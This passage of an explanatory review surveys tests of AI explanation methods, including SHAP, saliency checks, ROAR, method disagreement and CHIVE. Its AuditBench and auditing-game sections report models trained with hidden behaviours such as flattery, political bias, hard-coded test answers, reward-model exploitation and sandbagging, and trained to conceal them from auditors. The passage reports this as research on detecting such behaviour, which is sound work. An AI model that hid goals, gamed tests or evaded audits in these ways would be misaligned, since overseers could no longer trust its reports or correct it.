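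As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their SHAP values. If the gap between two features' attributions has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models, averaging M models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For one pair of measurements in a breast-cancer dataset, the formula gives about 120 models. In practice, the order still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models, but not at all with 50.

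For interchangeable features, Δ is 0, and adding more models will not determine their order. Their averages approach a tie, so the ranking is stable but incomplete. The averages will rarely be exactly equal in a finite sample, so someone must decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

Averaging also makes the explanation about a set of models rather than a single one. In our town, an average over many models would rank income and the guarantor equally. If the lender in fact uses 60C + 10B, this misleads an applicant who wants to know what the lender's model depends on. Attributions for that one model don't have to be stable under retraining, so the theorem is no objection to them. Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction and say they are not criticising SHAP's account of a single model.

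The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, dated 22 May 2026. They checked the central proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so there is little reason to doubt it. But Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real training, and some of the paper's other claims should be treated with caution. For example, the researchers say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, a figure that other researchers would need to reproduce.

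### Shapley values and logical relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that Shapley values can credit a feature that is logically irrelevant to a prediction. The paper calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

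One of their examples can be put in terms of loans. A lender approves people with steady income if they have low debt, and people without steady income if they have a guarantor. An applicant with steady income, high debt and a guarantor is refused. The guarantor is irrelevant to the refusal, because steady income and high debt together ensure it and no other minimal set of features does. But if approval counts as 1, refusal as 0 and all eight combinations of features are equally common, the guarantor still has a Shapley value of +1/8, compared with −1/4 for steady income and −3/8 for high debt.

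An irrelevant feature can even outrank the relevant ones. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue this using a decision tree with four features. The same pattern arises if a bank flags new customers who show exactly one of three warning signs and never flags existing customers. A new customer with no warning signs is not flagged. The absence of all three signs guarantees this, so being new is irrelevant to this outcome. If all 16 combinations of the four features are equally common, being new gets a Shapley value of 0.17, while the absence of each sign gets −0.12.

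*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but does not establish how they are distributed. Huang and Marques-Silva report that such cases were not at all uncommon in their tests. They also found that the SHAP software almost never ranked features in the same order as exact Shapley values, which is a separate problem with the approximation.

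One reply is that Shapley values measure something other than logical relevance. The guarantor's credit of 1/8 comes from cases in which the applicant's income is still unknown. In those cases, learning that the applicant has a guarantor should raise the estimated chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate part of this reply. They note that some methods aim to order features by importance instead of selecting a sufficient set, but they argue that the order is wrong too. Their argument assumes that a correct order must follow logical relevance.

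The reply justifies the formula, but not the way people usually read it. A refused applicant who sees +1/8 beside the guarantor may think that the guarantor helped their application, even though removing the guarantor would have changed nothing. Logical relevance and a single counterfactual edit both give that applicant a better answer.

Logical relevance does not distinguish between a feature that could change the prediction in many cases and one that could do so only in a single odd case. It also counts combinations of features that never occur in real people. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an importance score that is zero for irrelevant features, but computing it requires listing every minimal sufficient set, which they acknowledge would be difficult for complex models.

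### What the proofs leave standing

These results do not show that SHAP or integrated gradients calculates the wrong number. The applicant who has used the whole credit limit gets the same score as someone who has used none, so 0 is the correct difference between them. The mistake is to use that 0 to predict how the score would change if the applicant paid back a little.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to input changes small enough that the model is nearly a straight line. They also prove that complete and linear attributions carry no such guarantee, even for these small changes, because they depend on what the model does at the baseline.

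The theorem does not apply to linear models, because dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline average recovers its weight, unless that distance is zero. The weight still doesn't show whether the feature is related to the outcome. Suppose sensor x₁ records a signal plus noise and sensor x₂ records only that noise. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, and x₂ has a weight of −1 even though it is unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to such features, known as suppressor variables. This correctly describes the model, which does use x₂, but it would mislead a scientist looking for causes of the signal.

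Other restrictions on the model can help. If a score is known either to always rise or to always fall as debt increases, comparing an applicant with someone who has no debt shows which. Limiting how steeply the output can change is not enough, because the proof still holds for gentle slopes. The proof covers only the marginal form of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but have not proved one.

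A worst-case theorem also rules out a guarantee only over a rich class of models, most of which nobody would ever train, and it doesn't give an error rate. The 31% in the example above would change if *a* were drawn from a distribution other than a bell curve. The results on the eight datasets are better evidence about ordinary models, but they cover only small networks and two questions about one feature at a time.

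## Tests in which the right answer was planted

To measure how often an explanation method is right, researchers need models for which they already know the answer. A tester could build one by writing, for example, a lending formula in which a guarantor counts only alongside steady income, then hide the formula and see whether a method recovers the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on models with at most ten known features. A tester can also destroy what a model has learned. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned.

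Testers plant a behaviour in a large neural network by training it in, because nobody can write one in by hand. They know what the behaviour is but don't give the explanation method this information. A method can fail by missing the planted behaviour or by reporting one in a model that has none. Most tests measure only the first kind of failure.

### Randomising an image classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that produce a map of the pixels responsible for an image classifier's output. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. Randomising every layer removes anything the network learned about birds, so its map for a photograph of a bird should differ from the trained network's map.

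Plain gradients passed this test, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every layer was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. Such maps can be convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

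In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. Plain gradients again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

The results for integrated gradients depended on how one compared the maps. The bird remained visible after several layers had become random, and the maps stayed similar if one ignored plus and minus signs. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. To see how both can be true, suppose a model computes a weighted sum of four pixels, two white (1) and two black (0), and random weights replace the trained ones.

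| | White pixel | White pixel | Black pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, trained weights | 3 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, trained weights | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, random weights | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a black baseline, black pixels get an attribution of 0 whatever the weights are. The white pixels stand out in both maps, so a reader can tell only from the numbers that the model has changed. The test shows that a recognisable outline is no evidence that a model has learned anything. It doesn't show that the formula is wrong, because the attributions are correct for both models.

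Later work disputed what the test measures. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two of the methods that preserve the outline, and the new versions lost much of the outline when the weights were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to random weights, and that the outcome depends on the randomisation procedure. One possible reason is that random weights make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map could then change because of this noise, rather than because the method had captured what the network had learned.

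Passing both tests is weak evidence in a method's favor, because a method that used the model's parameters only to generate random noise would also pass. The tests are useful for ruling methods out, which is how Adebayo and colleagues presented them.

A developer can build a model to look harmless under explanation methods that work by changing its inputs.

### Random words with random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested attribution methods for biases of their own. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas in random order, and gave each sequence one of two labels at random. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to predict the labels. Because the labels did not depend on the tokens, the models did no better than chance.

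For each test sequence, six attribution methods picked the token that mattered most. Since no position carried any information, each of the 20 should have come first about 5% of the time. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance between the actual distribution and an even one, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1. These are the results for periods and commas, combined over ten training runs for each model:

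| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| A version of SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients without the final multiplication | 0.11 | 0.16 |

On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients were more even across positions but picked periods more often than commas. Across the three artificial datasets, explanations of ModernBERT were generally less biased towards certain positions than those of BERT, but more biased towards certain tokens.

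The source of the preferences is harder to identify. The labels were random, but a network trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function may depend heavily on the first token. All ten runs also started from the same pretrained model, so they could share this dependence. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the distance from an even distribution, mixes the model's preferences with the method's. They argue that the methods must add some preferences of their own, because different methods give different results for the same model. That is plausible, but a gradient and a removal effect can also differ because they measure different things.

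The study also checked two common measures of faithfulness. One keeps only the top token and the other removes it, and both record the change in the probability of the correct label. Both were close to zero for nearly every method, so neither identified the plain gradient as the most biased. The design makes this result almost inevitable, because if the labels are random, a change in the model's output raises the probability of the correct label about as often as it lowers it. The average should therefore be near zero for any explanation.

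Kamp and colleagues then tested a task that the models could learn: detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. They joined three sentences of the same kind in all six possible orders. If one sentence contains the strongest clue, it appears in each position equally often, so a method without a position preference should pick each position a third of the time. BERT's explanations pointed to the last sentence slightly more often, and most preferences were small. The strong preferences may therefore mainly affect models that have learned little. Someone debugging a poor classifier would be most likely to encounter them, because an attribution method always ranks some word first.

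### AuditBench

Researchers can also plant more complicated behaviour in a language model than a dependence on one word. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

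Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of the model for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of concealing it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of these models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further, either on example answers that did not reveal the behaviour or with a method called KTO, which also penalised answers that did.

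The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
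|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with an auxiliary model writing the contexts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with an auxiliary model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

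Most of the improvement came from the auxiliary model, which wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once, ran them all and returned the results. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat alone.

The 58.0% is an average of very different results. The text-continuation tool found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, so the average implies a rate of about 31% for those trained on conversations. The tool succeeded with the first two groups partly because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to produce similar text when asked to continue a document.

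Five of the tools read or changed the target model's activations. On average, they helped with only one of the four groups. The table gives the change in success rate compared with chat alone, in percentage points.

| | Concealed by example answers | Concealed by KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Planted with documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Planted with conversations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

These averages include the honesty tool, which did badly everywhere. Activation oracles did better and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into labelled patterns, helped little overall but made a large difference for a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. Chat alone revealed that model's behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model and 11 others to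 tune the tools. All 12 had learned to conceal their behaviour from example answers, so the results in that column may be somewhat too favourable to the tools.

The scoring is also generous, because an agent can succeed with nine wrong guesses and one right one, whereas a real auditor would have to find out which guess was right. The success rate doesn't show what the agent would report about a model with nothing planted. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this with a different auditor, which read a model's answers and could conclude that there was no hidden behaviour. For the original Llama model, it reached that conclusion in only 49% of trials with one prompt and 53% with another. With a third prompt, which included an instruction that the model must not deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that a model without a planted behaviour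 had none.

### Having the evidence and using it

Some AuditBench tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. To test a tool by itself, Sheshadri and colleagues gave its outputs to a language model that already knew the planted behaviour and asked whether each output was strong evidence for it. The agent's job is harder because it doesn't know the behaviour. To recognise a clue about test formats as evidence that a model cheats on programming tests, for example, the agent has to think of cheating first.

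In one case, the planted behaviour was writing fixed answers to pass programming tests the model couldn't solve honestly. The sparse autoencoder showed activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for fixed answers. In another case, the Petri summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour. The agent called it sycophancy, and the judge marked that answer wrong.

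In other runs, the agent never used the tool. This happened in two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue plain text. The auxiliary model reduced this problem by producing many examples from a single request.

A tool can also distract an agent from better work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, agents found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Pushing a model towards honesty caused a worse distraction, because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent then investigated them.

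A score in AuditBench measures the tool and Claude Haiku 4.5 together, so a low score doesn't show that the tool's output lacks the answer. A more capable agent might do better with the same output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that help from an auxiliary model may also matter less as agents improve.

### Checking the planted answer

This kind of test works only if training produced the intended behaviour, because otherwise an investigator that fails to find it has made no mistake.

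Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria before using them. Each model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the untrained model, by more than 20 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. Seven models passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, promote themselves and favour Russia.

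Kane and colleagues' screening doesn't directly undermine the AuditBench results, because they tested smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama did. But that is a less demanding standard than the one Kane and colleagues used, and the behaviour may have been barely present in some of the failed runs.

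Kane and colleagues wanted clear cases for testing their own method, so they used seven models with planted behaviours. They fine-tuned a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to learn it more readily. This distinguished all seven models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, even though the examples only resembled the planted behaviours. The method can only test for a behaviour that someone already suspects, and its rate of false alarms is unknown.

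Planting can also introduce unintended faults. In an early version of AuditBench, many KTO models finished their own message and then wrote the user's next one. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the training data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. They found no sign of the fault afterwards, but they acknowledge that the original Llama model may have other odd behaviours. An agent that reported one of those would fail the test even though its report was correct.

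### Auditing games

In an auditing game, auditors investigate a model without knowing what its makers planted in it. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two earlier games with human teams. In the 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, auditors who saw only the models' outputs could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers began to use AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

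Researchers at Anthropic used the model from the first game to test natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The habits share a single motive. The model has learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, wrongly prefer certain behaviors, so it adopts those behaviors. To win, the auditor has to name that motive, not just notice individual habits.

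Auditing agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. None of the agents could see the data that had planted the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained the autoencoders without that data, so the autoencoders' descriptions couldn't simply repeat it. Hiding the data from the agents is important because the tools that succeeded in earlier games worked by leading the auditor back to it. In a real audit, the relevant examples may be very rare, or no particular examples may be responsible.

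The improvement is at least fourfold, but the agents still failed in more than five of every six attempts. All the attempts involved one model with one motive, so repeating them can't show how well the autoencoders would work with a different motive. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

### How the planting changes the result

The AuditBench results varied as much with how the models were trained as with which tool the agents used. Averaged over the tools, agents found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models that learned it from documents and were trained on example answers to conceal it. The figure was 22.2% for models that learned the behaviour from conversations and were trained with KTO to conceal it. On this second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Some of the difference between the groups may come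 from how strongly each model showed its behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't hold constant.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods. Six used conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each either alone or mixed half and half with unrelated data. The seventh changed part of the data that the model's developers had used in a later stage of the original training. The researchers adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often when triggered.

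They then tried to detect the behaviour with activation oracles and three other tools that use activations. In most comparisons, the behaviour was much easier to read in some versions of the model than in others, even though the versions behaved almost alike. No ranking of the training methods held for every behaviour, tool and model. The main pattern was that behaviours worked into the original training were often harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that these results appear only as charts without full tables, and its researchers reran two of the tools for their own comparison.

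A likely reason is that training on a single theme leaves a general trace. If every new example is about submarines, the model may come to represent submarines a little even when the text is about gardening. A tool can detect that trace without revealing how the behaviour works. Szablewski and colleagues gave activation oracles only prompts unrelated to the behaviour, so the oracles depended on such a trace. A failure on these prompts isn't always an error, because a model that represents submarines only in military contexts may have nothing about them in its activations when the subject is gardening.

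The Taboo models, on which activation oracles did well, came from narrow training of this kind, so high scores on them may partly reflect how easy the secrets were to read. *Would this change your answer?* also says it is unclear whether gains in auditing games carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. However, the new study used very small models, and its most realistic method changed only one stage of training.

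The hardest behaviours to detect were generally those that a model had learned through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues collected answers from models with planted behaviours and used them to train new models from a different family. The new models showed the behaviours about as often as their teachers did, but the tools usually detected the behaviours far less well in the new models. Yet distillation can make a behaviour easier to find from a model's answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, an auditor that saw only three answers at least partly identified the behaviour in 78% of trials with distilled models, compared with 38% for the AuditBench models used to train them.

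## Tests of whether explanations predict behaviour

Most models have no deliberately planted behaviour to check an explanation against, but one can still test the predictions an explanation implies. For example, if the explanation is that a guarantor counts only alongside steady income, removing the guarantor from an applicant without steady income should not change the score. A good explanation lets an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes, a standard that Yanda Chen and colleagues named counterfactual simulatability in 2023.

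The standard tests only whether an explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour. It also needs a baseline, because an observer who knows how lenders usually think may predict the model's decisions well without an explanation.

### Removal curves

A common test of attributions uses only their order. A researcher removes the top-ranked feature and runs the model, then removes the next feature as well, and continues down the ranking. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. For the loan applicant with steady income (A), low debt (B) and a guarantor (C), three possible rankings give these curves:

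| Order of removal | Method that gives this order | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | Shapley values; removing one feature | 70, 10, 10, 0 |
| A, B, C | Adding one feature to an empty application | 70, 10, 0, 0 |
| B, C, A | Shapley values in reverse | 70, 60, 20, 0 |

The test correctly puts the reversed ranking last. But the method that gives the guarantor no credit has the steepest curve. Once income is removed, the guarantor adds nothing to the score, so removing low debt next lowers it more. An observer who relied on that method would predict that this applicant loses nothing if the guarantor backs out, when the real loss is 40 points. The curve also can't distinguish Shapley values, which credit the guarantor with 20 points, from removal effects, which credit it with 40, because both put the features in the same order.

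A further problem with images is that covering pixels produces pictures unlike any in the network's training data, and this alone may reduce its accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect with a network that correctly classified 76.7% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network, trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced, reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network had failed because it had not been trained on such pictures.

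Testing an explanation by removing features without retraining the model can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this with a small artificial dataset of 16 features, four of which carried information about the answer. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would for a good ranking. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until they reached the four informative features.

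### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy counts as a better result for the attribution method. They repeated this with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed, on three image collections, training five networks each time. They also tried two rankings that ignore the model, one random and one from an edge detector.

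Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over altered copies of the image, did no better than a single gradient. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than the random ranking. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance across the copies.

The worse-than-random results came partly from ranking pixels from highest to lowest attribution. This puts pixels with large negative attributions at the bottom, even though they strongly affect the output. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions from the three basic methods, all three slightly beat the random ranking, which is still a weak result for methods with access to the network's parameters.

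Another objection to retraining, made in *GANMEX* (2020), is that ROAR scores a series of new models, so its results are more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about the model being explained. In the loan example, suppose a lender uses 60A + 10B in the town where exactly the people with steady income have a guarantor. A correct explanation ranks income first. But if a researcher removes the income column and retrains, the new model can use the guarantor instead and lose no accuracy. A false explanation that ranks the guarantor first, debt second and income last therefore gets exactly the same ROAR curve as a true one that ranks income first, debt second and the guarantor last.

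Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. As they argue, removing more and more features does eventually reveal redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy, but the drop doesn't show which redundant features the original model used.

ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that its method scored slightly below two methods with smoother maps, and that smoothing its maps closed the gap. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) studied this systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They first removed half of each image in two ways that use no information from any model. On bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed scattered pixels and 28% accurate when they removed one solid rectangle. A network can fill in scattered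 missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't fill in a whole missing part such as the bird's head.

They then blurred attribution maps from several methods. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and amounts removed. It also improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the side effects of removal. These counts include improvements of any size, and some were small.

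Song and colleagues also give a small example in which an attribution map gets a better ROAR score after losing all information about the model. Each image has two random pixels, and the correct label is the colour of the first. The original map marks whichever pixel a particular model treats as important, which is sometimes the second. A map that always marks the first pixel, regardless of the model, scores better because removing that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

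Hanxiao Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, also notes that retraining raises doubts about faithfulness to the original model, and proposes a test without retraining. The test hides random parts of an image and checks whether the parts that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation. The model being explained is therefore the one being tested, but it is again run on images with parts missing.

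### When methods disagree about the same prediction

People who run several attribution methods usually have no test results to help them choose between the methods, only the explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

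Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these complaints. The last column applies them to the loan applicant, comparing the Shapley values (40, 10, 20) with the gains from adding each feature alone to an empty application (20, 10, 0). The first four measures use the top two features.

| Measure | What it counts | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods list | 0.50 |
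| Rank agreement | Share listed by both in the same position | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Share listed by both with the same sign | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both put in the same order | 0.67 |

Neither method is wrong about the model here, despite the low scores. Two methods can also differ when their scores are perfect. Shapley values and removal effects agree on all six measures, but the guarantor gets twice as many points under one as under the other.

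The experiments compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets, of which two were tables, one was news text and one was images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked features in negatively correlated orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored large patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001.

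Some of the scores need a comparison with chance. The COMPAS data have seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two sets of five features drawn from seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. A fairly high score on that measure therefore doesn't show that the methods agree.

On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. They may have disagreed because the first pair measures slopes, while the second estimates contributions. Sarpong and Commey would say that the question of which pair is right is usually badly posed.

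Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants who chose a method often chose KernelSHAP. In 86% of responses about how they resolve disagreements, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to interactions and dependence between features, and looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. For the loan score, splitting the applicants by income removes the disagreement, which no choice of method would have settled. Among applicants with steady income, the score is 20 + 10B + 40C, so adding the guarantor, removing the guarantor and computing Shapley values all give the guarantor 40 points. Among the other applicants, all three methods give the guarantor 0.

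*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a reason to look more closely, and agreement as a sign that an explanation is robust. Relying on agreement is riskier than following up disagreement. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so their agreement may show only that KernelSHAP used enough samples. Disagreement can also come from noise, as Patel's repeat runs of LIME showed. Krishna and colleagues used large samples to guard against this.

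### CHIVE

A specific edit to the input can settle what a comparison of explanations can't. *Would this change your answer?* builds a large test from such edits, using a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It looks for odd behaviour that nobody planted, mostly in real conversations between people and chatbots, and works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
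2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
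4. Another judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and weakly supported investigations are dropped.

In the worked case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that it gives 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the two parameters "a" and "b" cut this to 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

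| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names made neutral (a, b) | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |

The error depends mostly on having both names, just as the guarantor's 40 points depend on steady income. The four-run calculation used for pairs of features gives an interaction of about 87 − 17 − 7 + 3 = 66 points, more than two-thirds of the error rate. The investigator could also rule out the surrounding code, which a reader might well have suspected as the cause.

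CHIVE judges claims by the measured effects of the edits rather than by the investigator's written explanations, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE counts a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and leaves out everything in between. With 30 responses before and after an edit, a difference of 10 or 15 points can easily be due to chance, but a difference of 50 almost never is.

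The false claims are plausible, because each comes from an edit that the investigator thought worth trying. Further filters removed claims that named a vague cause, came from an edit that changed several things at once, or relied on a result that did not repeat. For Gemma, this filtering and balancing true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining claims are cleaner than the questions people usually have about a model, but the main result was the same on the unfiltered set.

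### Reading activations did not help

The researchers gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the prompt, the target model's response and one claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs the predictor could also query a tool that reads the target model's activations (an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder) up to five times. The scores below are AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

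| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for a version of that model that reasons before answering. Varying the number of requests and the amount of output made no difference. Several of the researchers had helped develop the oracles and the autoencoders, so they had good reason to hope for a better result and probably knew how to use the tools.

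The predictor did make some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of computer-generated code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned stopping compiler optimisation but never the surrounding code. The predictor treated this as possible evidence of a memorised association and correctly raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.72.

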